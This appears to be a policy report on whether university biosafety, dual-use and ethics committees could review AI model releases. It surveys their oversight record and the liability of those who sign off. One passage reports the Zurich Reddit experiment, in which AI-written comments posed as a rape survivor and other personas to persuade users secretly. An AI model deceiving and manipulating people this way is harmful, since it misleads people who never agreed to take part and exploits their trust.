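Some projects, like Alpaca, are too quick and cheap to have a real planning stage, so the committee would first see the finished model. Even then, changing the data and retraining the model would be much less to ask of the team than it would have been for Evo 2.

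## What the record of these bodies shows

Reviewing a model during planning and again before release would work only if the committee did its job. American universities have had biosafety committees for fifty years and ethics boards for about as long, so there is a record to examine. A committee can fail by missing a hazard or by delaying safe work, and fixing one failure often makes the other worse. Instead of measuring either failure directly, most studies count minutes, meetings and delays, which are much easier to count than prevented accidents.

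### Biosafety committees and their minutes

NIH has long required IBCs to give their minutes to anyone who asks. In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, requested minutes from IBCs. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) reports that he faxed 390 committees. His published survey covered 439 committees at universities, institutes and companies, and rated fewer than 5% of them "adequate" on openness, according to the UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*.

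Five San Diego companies had government grants for genetic work but no committee. The University of California, Davis, counted a biosafety officer from Berkeley and an employee of a local biotechnology company as its independent community members. Hammond told Undark that Utah State, a center of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

Hammond was a campaigner, and he measured openness rather than safety. A committee can review research carefully and still be slow to answer a fax. GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005) reported that the committees and NIH had replied that many universities misunderstood broadly written guidelines. That could plausibly explain missing minutes, but not missing committees.

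Other researchers surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reports that many of the committees that replied weren't training their members, and many approved projects without involving the full committee, both of which broke NIH's rules. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to ensure that relevant experiments reached the committee. This matters more than the missing minutes, because a committee can't catch a hazard in a project it never sees. The surveys may also overstate compliance, since a committee that barely existed was unlikely to reply. Margaret Race, an ecologist who studied how communities decide on high-containment laboratories, reviewed several years of such data in *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, a 2008 talk at Stanford, and concluded that the system needed immediate improvement or replacement.

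Virginia Tech shows that a bad committee can recover. Around 2007 NIH decided the university's IBC wasn't working properly and made it re-examine all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who later chaired the committee, told Undark that scientists had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". Under the new system he read protocols of 50 to 100 pages, sent each to members who knew the subject, and looked for a reviewer at another university if nobody on campus did. He was seeking tenure at the time, and the job sometimes meant telling senior professors that their work wasn't good enough. He concluded that IBCs can be effective with a committed chair and the university's support.

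Undark repeated Hammond's test on a small scale in October 2021, asking eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent both minutes and an invitation, and a fifth had its minutes ready after almost five months.

The meetings were better than the delays suggested. Undark's reporter watched three, and the members argued about safety. One committee debated which biosafety level a study needed. At Columbia, an outside community member raised a serious question about whether a laboratory that wanted to work with both SARS and MERS viruses could reliably keep them from mixing. Three meetings with a journalist present can't represent the whole system, but they are among the few direct observations of IBCs at work.

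Private companies run many of the newer IBCs. By 2022 three firms ran more than 1,000, mostly for biotechnology companies and for clinics testing gene therapies and vaccines. One firm, Advarra, aimed to review a proposal within six business days. Another charged about $6,000 a year and paid its committee members about $150 a meeting. Critics worry that a firm known for refusing projects would lose customers. Advarra answers that the committee's decision doesn't affect anyone's pay, and that rubber-stamping proposals would ruin its reputation. Commercial IBCs do show that review can be fast when full-time staff prepare it, but no published comparison seems to show whether they miss more hazards than campus IBCs.

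NIH did little to find out how well any of these committees worked. Jessica Tucker, then a senior official there, told Undark that the agency didn't audit IBCs because "that isn't really our role as a funder". It stepped in when it heard of a problem, as it had at Virginia Tech.

Since 2025, NIH has addressed the secrecy by requiring committees to post their minutes online. Its draft policy is meant to fix guidelines that can take up a committee's time with harmless modified cells without requiring it to review a dangerous natural microbe. Neither change includes routine audits of the committees' decisions.

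### Dual-use review

When the papers on bird flu in ferrets reached the federal advisory board in late 2011, the scientists had already finished the experiments. Gerald Epstein of RAND writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the United States had no general policy for such work. The board could only advise. When it reversed its advice in March 2012, its members unanimously recommended publishing one revised paper in full but split 12 to 6 on the other.

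*H5N1*, a critical account of the board's role, describes leaks and inaccurate press reports that members couldn't correct because they had promised confidentiality. The Dutch government also invoked export-control law before the board could review the revised papers. Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the work, which ended up lasting a year. Neither paper has led to any known misuse, which is consistent with the decision to publish but doesn't show that the risk was small.

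The government then tried to move the decision to before the experiment. From the end of 2017, the health department, HHS, had to review any proposal it might fund that was reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, the earlier name for a PEPP. Seven years later it had reviewed four:

| Submitted for review | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2018 (two projects) | Approved, with changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks |
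| 2019 | Funded only for the parts that didn't involve enhanced pathogens |
| 2024 | Not approved |

The reviewers changed, cut or refused every project they saw, but they may have missed others that needed review. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, surveyed American biosafety staff that spring and asked whether their workplaces did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Of the 361 who answered, 63 said yes. Some of them probably worked at the same institutions, but Epstein thinks the answers still suggest that dozens of institutions did such research, while federal reviews averaged fewer than one a year. Either the staff misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

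Misunderstanding probably explains much of the gap. The definition covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, which few experiments produce, and it exempted surveillance and vaccine development. The misunderstanding is itself a concern, because the system relies on scientists and campus staff to recognize which research meets the definition.

GAO, Congress's audit office, had already found in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that the policy was unclear about how HHS reviewed and approved proposals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO recommended more public information about the reviewers and a written standard for "reasonably anticipated", the phrase used to decide which projects got special review. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and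 Implementation* cites press reports from early 2019 that HHS had approved new experiments with enhanced pathogens without telling the public. GAO was still asking for more openness in January 2026, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research* reports.

The best-known argument over this rule concerned a grant that paid for bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that the grant fell outside the special review, and decided the same at renewal. It did require the scientists to stop and report if a modified virus grew to more than ten times the level of the original. Epstein thinks NIH was within its rights, given how much judgment the definition required. A test-score threshold for an AI model would work the same way, and it too would depend on the lab reporting the result.

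### The Boston University dispute

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a preprint about a virus they had made by putting the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original COVID-19 strain. The combined virus killed 80% of the laboratory mice infected with it, compared with none for Omicron and 100% for the original strain.

Newspapers reported that the university had created a deadlier virus, and an official at the NIH institute that funds infectious disease research said the agency should have heard about the plan beforehand. The university answered that its IBC and the city's public health commission had approved the work. It said it hadn't needed to tell NIH because it had paid for the experiments itself and NIH grants had only helped develop some of the tools.

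This happened in one of the most closely supervised places in the country. In March of that year, Undark had reported that Boston University voluntarily posted all its IBC minutes, and that an independent city committee had to approve any work done in the city at the two highest biosafety levels. Two committees had therefore looked at the experiment, but the funder still learned of it from the news.

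It isn't clear that anyone missed a hazard. The new virus was more dangerous to mice than Omicron but less dangerous than the original strain. The rules didn't specify which comparison counted, or whether a grant that pays for a laboratory's tools gives the funder a say over experiments done with them. The same funding question would come up if a university team used private money to fine-tune model weights produced under a federal grant.

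### Dual-use content in preprints

Committee decisions don't show how much risky information gets published anyway. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate that from bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for terms such as the names of listed pathogens, which left 2,361. They then had an AI model, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, most adapted from the 2024 policy and similar rules. The model scored each paper three times, and a paper counted as flagged if its average reached 3 on any criterion.

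The model flagged 232 papers, which is 23% of a group the search had already picked out for mentioning dangerous things, not 23% of all biology preprints. If it flagged the rest of the 2,361 papers at the same rate, the flagged papers would make up about 1% of the whole collection.

Sharma and colleagues warn that they measured which information appears in titles and abstracts, not whether anyone could use it to cause harm. They didn't read the methods sections, where the usable detail would be, and had no large-scale check by human experts. They didn't look at whether a committee had reviewed the work, so a flagged paper may have gone through a full dual-use review and had its dangerous details removed. The study is therefore not evidence that committees missed 232 hazards.

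The scores also depended heavily on which model assigned them. For the papers the search selected, GPT-4.1's scores averaged 1.16 across all the criteria, while those from an open-weight OpenAI model averaged 0.19. Even when GPT-4.1 scored the same paper repeatedly, its scores were consistent enough for exploratory conclusions on only eight of the 17 criteria. Both models still distinguished relevant papers from irrelevant ones, since 500 random preprints that the search had not selected scored close to zero.

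Sharma and colleagues suggest that IBCs use a tool like this to decide which submissions an expert should read first. That seems reasonable, and a university could do the same with the papers that accompany its AI models. It would first have to compare the tool's choices with those of human reviewers.

### The projects suspended in 2025

The clearest case of needless obstruction came from the federal government. After the May 2025 executive order, NIH told the scientists it funded to check their current work for dangerous gain-of-function research. By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, more than the first press reports had. These figures match those in Reardon's 2026 story for *Science*, which 虎嗅网 carries in translation. NIH has since paused at least several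 more.

Twelve of the tuberculosis awards fell under the part of the order about making a microbe resistant to treatment. Most of the suspended studies looked for genes that let the bacterium survive antibiotics or hide from the immune system, and some were attempts to weaken it. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and didn't use pathogens directly.

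Treatment Action Group has an interest in this research, and a few of the studies may have fitted the order's wording, since studying how a microbe becomes resistant can involve growing resistant ones. But NIH's reviewers seem to have disagreed with some of the suspensions. The group cites a *Washington Post* report that the agency's deputy director overrode them to add nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they had judged safe. A letter from the same official listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

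Federal officials, not campus committees, caused the suspensions by applying a broad definition to projects the committees had already allowed. The American Society for Microbiology protested that the suspended work was already under a high level of scrutiny.

### Ethics boards

Researchers have studied IRBs more than the other two bodies. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of American boards, which reported wide differences in how the boards were organized, how they worked and what they decided. None of the studies established whether the boards protected research participants, and research on the other two bodies has the same gap.

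The most telling studies follow a single project through many boards. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) needed approval at 43 sites for a low-risk study of clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted the study from review, although it didn't qualify for an exemption. Ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full board review, and one rejected it as too dangerous. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

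These differences are hard to defend as protection for participants, because 23 of the boards required consent-form sections that didn't apply to the study, and 12 asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants. Two of those 12 insisted on the changes. The episode contains both kinds of failure, sometimes in the same decision. The later rule that such studies use a single IRB removes the duplication but doesn't ensure that the one board decides correctly.

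GAO tested boards more directly in 2009. Its investigators invented a company and a surgical gel, wrote a plan for testing the gel on people, and sent it to three commercial IRBs. Two rejected the plan as unsafe. The third approved it unanimously, without discovering that the company and the gel were fake. Three boards are too few to give a failure rate, and GAO didn't choose them at random. The test still shows that an applicant could keep trying until a board approved the plan, which is a good reason to make developers disclose any earlier refusal when they submit a model for review.

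Federal inspectors were unlikely to catch the third board. In a separate 2023 report on IRBs, GAO found that the responsible HHS office oversaw about 2,300 boards and aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, each board would be inspected about once every 600 years. The Food and Drug Administration inspected more often, averaging 133 inspections a year across about 1,100 boards. GAO also recommended that the government work out how to measure whether IRBs are effective, which nobody had done in the twelve years since Abbott and Grady's review.

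### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They wanted to know how persuasive the AI would be. In some comments, the AI pretended to be a rape survivor, a trauma counselor, or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its members hadn't agreed to take part in the study.

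A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan in advance. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible, and follow the platform's rules. Its advice wasn't binding, and the researchers went ahead without following all of it. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on general values to ones tailored to each user's personal details without going back to the committee.

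The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and said the committee would review such studies more strictly. The researchers argued that the work was important enough to justify the deception but decided not to publish it.

Zurich's committee recognized the hazard, and the failure came afterwards. More expertise wouldn't have helped much, but the power to refuse a project and a rule requiring a new review after a major change of plan probably would have. Germany's committees for security-relevant research are also only advisory. A university that gives a committee only an advisory role over model releases should expect confident teams to ignore it sometimes.

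### What defenders say

Defenders of these committees say the record is bound to look bad because successes go unrecorded. If an IBC makes a laboratory use stronger containment and nobody falls ill, there is no incident to report. Researchers also change their plans before submitting them because they know what the committee will ask, and those changes don't appear in the minutes.

There is some evidence that these reviews are more than box-ticking. HHS approved its first two enhanced-pathogen projects only after changes, and some researchers who went through Stanford's Ethics and Society Review named specific things they had redesigned. In the survey by Gillum and colleagues, 93 of 180 university respondents said their institution reviewed experiments for dual-use risks even where federal policy didn't require it. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant who used to work for the federal government,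 told Undark that institutions have good reasons to avoid a weak program and that in her experience few have one.

Committees also improve after criticism. Boston University's *Culture of Safety Task Force Findings* (2016) recommended changing the membership of the university's IBC so that the committee would have the expertise to review every application. It also recommended written confirmation that researchers had been trained and a way to suspend those who broke the rules. The Boston committee later posted all its minutes, and by then it was much better than the committees Hammond surveyed.

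There can also be good reasons for secrecy. In *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, researchers responding to proposals for tighter federal rules ask the government to balance openness against the need to protect scientists from attack. Virologists have received threats, and meeting minutes can reveal where a laboratory keeps dangerous material.

A committee that does nothing could also argue that its successes are invisible, but a committee's performance can be tested. In GAO's undercover test and the study of 43 clinics, different boards received the same plan. A university system could do this openly with invented model releases, some of them hazardous. NIH also created a natural test when it made Virginia Tech re-examine its old approvals. The share of projects that needed changes the second time would have shown roughly how much the first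 committee had missed.

### Which failures come from the committee form

Some of these weaknesses would affect any campus committee that reviewed AI models, and more money and better-drafted rules would reduce but not eliminate them. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers who has long criticized American biosafety policy, says an institution has a conflict of interest when it judges research it will carry out. But he has served on his own university's IBC for 20 years and thinks it works well, so the conflict evidently doesn't ruin every committee. Boards also disagree with one another, because each has different members applying general principles with little feedback. And a committee depends on researchers to bring it their projects.

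Unclear rules explain more of the dual-use record than weak committees do, and better committees wouldn't have prevented any of the following problems. HHS's reviewers seem to have been strict with the four projects they received, but biosafety staff and the government couldn't agree on which projects needed that review. In Boston, two committees followed the local rules, and the dispute was about a reporting duty that nobody had spelled out. The tuberculosis suspensions came from an overly broad definition.

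Staffing matters as well. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national survey, found that programs vary widely between institutions. In the 2024 survey, only 20% of respondents from institutions with a single biosafety specialist reported reviews beyond the federal dual-use policy, compared with 56% at institutions with five or more. Respondents on the larger teams also rated their system for reporting violations higher, at 3.99 out of 5 against 3.32. The extra staff may not fully explain these differences, because universities with large teams tend to do more of the risky research and respondents were partly grading themselves.

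Universities also seem to staff oversight better when it is more strongly enforced. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) identifies only one American program in this field with real legal penalties, the one for select agents, which are the pathogens and toxins under the strictest federal controls. University respondents rated their funding for select-agent oversight at 2.87 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for dual-use review and 1.83 for the review of enhanced pathogens, both of which rested on grant conditions. A university would probably budget less for AI model review than for any of these three if the review were a voluntary campus policy with no law or grant behind it.

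## Who is liable when a committee signs off

Legal penalties may get universities to fund oversight properly, but they also make people more careful about what they sign. The 2026 policy puts that pressure mostly on the scientist and the university. Committee members analyze the riskier projects, but the policy doesn't require them to attest to anything.

### What each signer vouches for

| Who | Action under the 2026 policy | What they vouch for |
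|---|---|---|
| Lead scientist | Signs a written attestation before applying for federal money | Whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research |
| University | Attests for every federal life sciences proposal | Someone evaluated the project, and the scientist classified it correctly |
| Designated contact, a university official who deals with the funding agency | Certifies every application | The proposal is accurate and truthful |
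| Institutional review entity (IRE) | Analyzes potential DGOF projects and keeps records | Nothing beyond its own findings |

The university's promise is the hardest to keep. Under the 2024 policy, a university certified that it followed the oversight process, which it could do by signing the front page of a grant application. It can check whether it followed the process, but it can't be nearly as sure that a scientist classified a project correctly, especially since the policy leaves "substantial risk" undefined.

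A funding agency can punish a violation by ending current grants and barring the scientist or the university from federal life sciences money for up to five years. It may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's. The U.S. Government mentions deliberate false negatives, meaning attestations that wrongly clear a project. But an agency can impose the same penalties for a failure to "recognize and report" dangerous results that nobody expected, which could be an honest mistake.

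Agencies have until 16 January 2027 to write these terms into their awards. Harvard Medical School still listed the policy as a future change in mid-November, so many current grants probably don't contain the terms yet.

The 2024 policy was milder, but section 5.6 still allowed an agency to suspend, limit or end funding, and to refuse future money for other life sciences research at the same university. It set no period of exclusion and didn't mention the False Claims Act, which the 2026 policy cites by section number.

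### The False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish contractors who cheated the government during the Civil War. It now covers anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or a false statement that matters to such a claim. The U.S. Code's *False claims* section defines "knowingly" to include deliberately avoiding learning the truth or recklessly disregarding it, and the government doesn't have to prove that the person meant to defraud anyone.

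The defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If a laboratory won a $1 million grant with a recklessly false attestation, and a court counted the whole grant as the loss, the laboratory would owe $3 million plus penalties. If the laboratory reported itself within 30 days of learning the facts, before any investigation had begun, and cooperated fully, the court could reduce the $3 million to $2 million.

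Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, typically 15% to 30%. A technician who knew the attestation was false could therefore receive $450,000 to $900,000 of the $3 million. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Most of the money recovered that year came from health care. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected one constitutional challenge to whistleblower suits but sent two others back to the lower court, as Crowell & Moring's *Next Stop, Supreme Court?* (2026) explains.

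In 2019, Duke paid $112.5 million to settle claims that a researcher's falsified data had supported its grant applications. The whistleblower, a former colleague, received $33.75 million. WilmerHale's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting Federal Grant*, written in response to a later settlement by the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, advises research institutions to check their applications for misleading statements. Both cases involved alleged misrepresentations, which are quite different from an honest disagreement over a definition.

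Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions protect people who disagree honestly. In *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), the Court held that a broken requirement must be material, meaning that it really matters to the government's decision to pay, and that the defendant must know it matters. In 2023, in a case about the SuperValu pharmacies, the Court added that this knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed at the time. A scientist who sincerely thought a project was outside the definition therefore has a good defense, unlike one who suspected otherwise and signed anyway.

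The 2026 policy directs agencies to make every recipient confirm that compliance is material to payment. This will help the government in court, but it won't settle whether compliance is material, because the Supreme Court held that the government's label isn't decisive. For the same reason, a knowingly false certification under the 2024 policy could have led to a suit even without such a clause. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) lists the clause's precise reach among the open questions, since it depends on the wording of each award.

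State universities have an extra defense. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that whistleblowers can't use the False Claims Act to sue a state, and courts usually treat a state university as part of the state. Whistleblowers may still be able to sue its employees personally.

The Act currently matters very little for AI models. The state university lab with the genome model can truthfully attest that its project involves no biological agent, and that statement stays true even if the model turns out to be dangerous. Liability under the Act would become a real risk if a funder made safety testing a condition of a grant. In a close precedent from cybersecurity, Penn State paid $1.25 million in 2024 to settle claims that it hadn't met the security requirements in its defense and NASA contracts.

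### Lawsuits over research approvals

People hurt in research have sued under ordinary state law, and these cases are the best guide to what might happen to a committee that approves a model's release.

*Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* began with a 1990s study of lead paint in Baltimore. Researchers at the institute, a children's research center affiliated with Johns Hopkins, compared cheaper ways of reducing lead dust in rented homes where young children lived. Two families argued that the researchers had failed to warn them properly about the lead. The trial judges dismissed the claims because they thought the researchers owed the children no legal duty.

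Maryland's highest court reversed this in 2001. It held that a consent form can create a contract, and that the relationship between researchers and participants can create a duty of care. The court did not decide whether the institute had been negligent, and it returned the cases for trial. It also criticized the Johns Hopkins ethics board that had approved the study, calling such boards in-house bodies that weren't objective enough. But the families hadn't sued the board, so the criticism had no direct legal consequences for its members.

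Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager from Arizona with an inherited liver disorder, died in September 1999 during a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. His family sued a year later. The defendants included the university, three researchers, a company that one of them had founded, and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The family named the hospital because its ethics board had taken part in reviewing the trial, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Experts speculate about potential effects of Gelsinger lawsuit* (2000).

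The family also sued Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist who had advised the researchers. He and a former head of the health system were dismissed from the case. The other defendants then settled in November 2000, about six weeks after the family sued (*Penn, Gelsingers settle lawsuit*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2000). The settlement amount is secret. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether an ethics board or an adviser can be liable for a bad approval.

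The government brought its own civil case over alleged false statements and claims. In 2005 Penn agreed to pay $517,496 and Children's National Medical Center in Washington $514,622, and both promised to change how they protect participants (Relias Media's *Settlement reached in Gelsinger death*). Penn and its researchers did not admit the allegations (The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case*). The U.S. Attorney's Office's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005) called the case a "model enforcement action" because it included individual researchers as well as institutions.

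An approval may also have little to do with what went wrong. Gelsinger's liver function was outside the study's limits 24 hours before the infusion, according to *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania*. A board can reasonably answer that the researchers didn't follow the plan it approved.

Some later suits named board members personally. In 2001, participants in a cancer vaccine trial in Tulsa sued the members of a University of Oklahoma board. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year because the federal research rules don't give participants a right to sue. The judge didn't rule on whether the members had been careless.

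In Alabama, families of premature babies sued the members of a university board that had approved a study of oxygen levels. They lost in 2018, when a federal appeals court found that the families hadn't shown that taking part in the study had injured the babies. The case shows that difficulty proving injury can defeat such a claim, but the court did not hold that board members are immune from these claims in general.

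### Who pays if a member is sued

Volunteers on a committee are very unlikely to lose their homes over its decisions, because universities usually promise to indemnify them. This means the university pays their legal costs and any damages, as long as they acted in good faith and within their role. A new committee for AI models should get this promise in writing, particularly for its outside members, who aren't employees.

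State universities have further protection because claimants can sue a state for negligence only as far as it has agreed to be sued. Many states limit the damages or require the claimant to sue the state instead of the employee. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects unpaid volunteers at nonprofits and public bodies from most negligence claims, but not from those for gross negligence. It's less clear whether the act covers a professor who sits on a committee as part of a paid job.

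These protections are financial. They can't restore a scientist's eligibility for grants or spare a committee member two years of depositions, and a private university would normally still have to pay the claim.

### A negligence claim over released weights

An ethics board approves a study with a plan, a list of participants and an end date, whereas a committee that clears model weights approves a file that strangers can alter and keep using for years. Suppose a stalker retrains a university's face-recognition model, uses it to find a woman who has moved away from him, and attacks her. She can sue him, but he probably has no money, so her lawyer considers suing the university and its committee.

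She would have to prove that they owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that they broke it, and that this caused her injury in a way they could have foreseen.

**Duty.** The children in *Grimes* were taking part in a study, while this woman had no connection with the university. American courts don't usually impose a duty to prevent a stranger's crimes. They are more willing to find a duty when the defendant's own action created the risk, and publishing the weights was an action. A duty is therefore easier to establish for the researchers and the university than for the committee, which only reviewed what someone else had made.

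Conducting a review could still create a duty that didn't exist before. In many states, people who take on a safety task for another party can owe a duty to outsiders if their carelessness increases the danger, if they took over a duty that party already owed, or if someone relied on their work and was hurt as a result.

If a lab would have published a model anyway, a committee's poor review doesn't obviously increase the danger, though it might if the lab skipped its own tests because it expected the committee to check the model. The bigger worry is that other people will rely on the review. A company that builds the model into a product, for example, might take fewer precautions because the model is labeled "reviewed for safety." In 1969 a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the owner of *Good Housekeeping*, because the magazine had given the shoes its seal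 of approval without, she claimed, testing them properly.

The woman in the example never saw a badge, so a claim based on reliance would do little to help her. A university can reduce this risk for everyone by publishing what its committee checked and avoiding the word "safe".

If the committee's minutes mention stalking, a claimant who was stalked can use them as evidence that the harm was foreseeable. A third person's crime can break the legal link between a careless act and an injury, but often doesn't when the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. A committee asked to consider misuse would struggle to argue later that it could not have foreseen it.

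Most claims would probably fail on causation. A stalking victim would have to show that the stalker used the released model, though nobody logs what people do with downloaded weights. She would also have to show that a careful committee would have refused or restricted the release, and that he couldn't have found her with another model. Plenty of face-recognition software is public. The marginal-risk argument for open release therefore also works as a legal defense. It would protect the makers of an ordinary language model like Apertus very well, but would protect the makers of a biological model with no public equivalent much less.

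Victims of fraud would face another obstacle, since courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for losses that are purely financial.

American courts don't seem to have decided whether the publisher of model weights, or a committee that cleared the release, owes anything to the victims of an altered copy. Nor have they settled whether weights are a product, for which a maker can be liable without being careless, or information. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom guide wasn't liable to two readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on it, because the ideas in a book aren't a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the company behind a chatbot app. That company ran the service itself, so the ruling is a weak guide to the liability of a university that gives its weights away.

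New EU liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product and apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Many academic releases should qualify for this exemption, but a model might not if the university also sells access to it.

Open-source licenses usually provide a model "as is" and disclaim all liability. That gives the university a decent defense against claims by a hospital or company that downloaded the model, although courts may not enforce a disclaimer against gross negligence. It gives almost no defense against a claim by the injured woman, who never accepted the license. A ban on harmful uses at least shows that the university didn't invite them. Some licenses also make users promise to cover the developer's legal costs, but the university couldn't rely on a stalker to do so.

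### Refusal, delay or paperwork

People commonly make two predictions about how liability would affect a review committee. One is that members would refuse or delay anything doubtful, because someone hurt by a release might sue them, while nobody will sue over a useful model that was never released. The other is that members would formally approve nearly everything and write down as little as possible, because their notes could become evidence.

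Evidence from research compliance suggests that oversight slows research more than it blocks it. When 43 boards reviewed the same low-risk study of veterans' clinics, only one rejected it, but the approvals took 19 months in total. Research on select agents, the field with the strongest legal penalties, shows a similar pattern. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after Congress tightened the law in 2001 and 2002. The number of papers rose, but the funding spent per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. Congress had also greatly increased funding for the field, and new laboratories take time to publish, so the law probably explains only part of the change.

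Fear of lawsuits probably won't make committees record less overall, but there is a real danger that it will turn approval into a paper exercise. Michelle Mello, David Studdert and Troyen Brennan predicted in 2003 that the new lawsuits would make ethics boards' reviews more legalistic and mechanical. In the veterans' study, boards demanded irrelevant consent-form sections, which fits that prediction.

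The 2026 federal policy also requires an IRE to keep all the records needed to show compliance. Baer advises universities to document the committee's deliberations and the scientific basis for each classification. A committee with no records would find it hard to show that it hadn't been reckless.

The gap is more likely to be in what committee members write down. If a signer's actual belief decides a False Claims Act case, an email admitting "I'm not comfortable with this one" is especially damaging evidence, so lawyers will tell members to raise such doubts by telephone. The record will then probably contain many forms and test scores but very little about what worried members. That would be a serious loss for the review of AI models, because later committees would have few other past cases to learn from.

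None of this evidence separates the effect of fearing lawsuits from the effects of other pressures. Ethics boards also worry about federal inspections and bad publicity, both of which existed before anyone sued a board member. But the evidence suggests that a university should worry more about slow reviews with uninformative records than about a wave of refusals.

### Four ways to limit the risk

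Signatories should attest to what they did, because nobody can honestly attest that a set of weights is safe when any downloader can change them. Their statement could identify the exact file by its checksum (a short code computed from the file, which almost certainly changes if anyone alters it) and list the tests the lab ran, including those on a retrained copy, the results, and who repeated the tests. It would remain true even if someone later altered the model.

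A committee could complete every step and still clear a model that it privately thought dangerous. To prevent that, the signers should also confirm that they know of no other result that points to serious danger. Lying about that would be a much clearer wrong than misjudging a risk, and much easier to prove.

A safe harbor protects people from some kinds of liability if they followed a recognized standard. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A business that followed an accepted cybersecurity framework can use that as a defense when customers sue it for failing to protect their data. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, proposed a similar defense for AI developers certified by an approved private body.

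Universities can't grant themselves a safe harbor from liability, so it would need legislation. It would also need a testing standard, and biological models don't have an agreed one. If a legislature adopted today's tests, they could be out of date within a year or two, and developers would still be protected for passing them. A safe harbor should therefore require current tests and exclude anyone who hid a bad result. It could also leave victims without compensation, even when a better review would have protected them. A researcher on a small academic team that did everything the standard required might still argue that they are the wrong person to sue, and a legislature could reasonably agree.

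Universities already insure against many kinds of claims, and extending that coverage to a review committee is a cheap way to reassure its members. But coverage for AI is shrinking. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A university should check whether its insurer has adopted them. In the worst cases, such as a pandemic, no university policy could cover the damage. An insurer might do more good by requiring test results before covering a release than by paying claims, though it would add another party with its own reasons to be cautious.

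The committee could advise while a named, paid official makes the final decision and signs it. Federal practice already tends this way. The U.S. Government's 2024 policy reserved the final funding decision on enhanced pathogens for a senior official, normally of assistant secretary rank or above. Under NIH's draft biosafety policy, the university's authorized representative would sign the assurance of compliance. An official has staff, legal advice and the authority to hold up a release, and everyone knows whom to ask about the decision. Volunteers on the committee would be freer to write down their doubts if they weren't the ones signing.

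The obvious risk is that the official answers to a university president who wants the release to go ahead. Ethics boards have a good rule for this. Officials can block a study that the board approved, but they can't approve one that it refused. Under the same rule for model weights, the official would be responsible for a release but couldn't approve one that the reviewers had refused.
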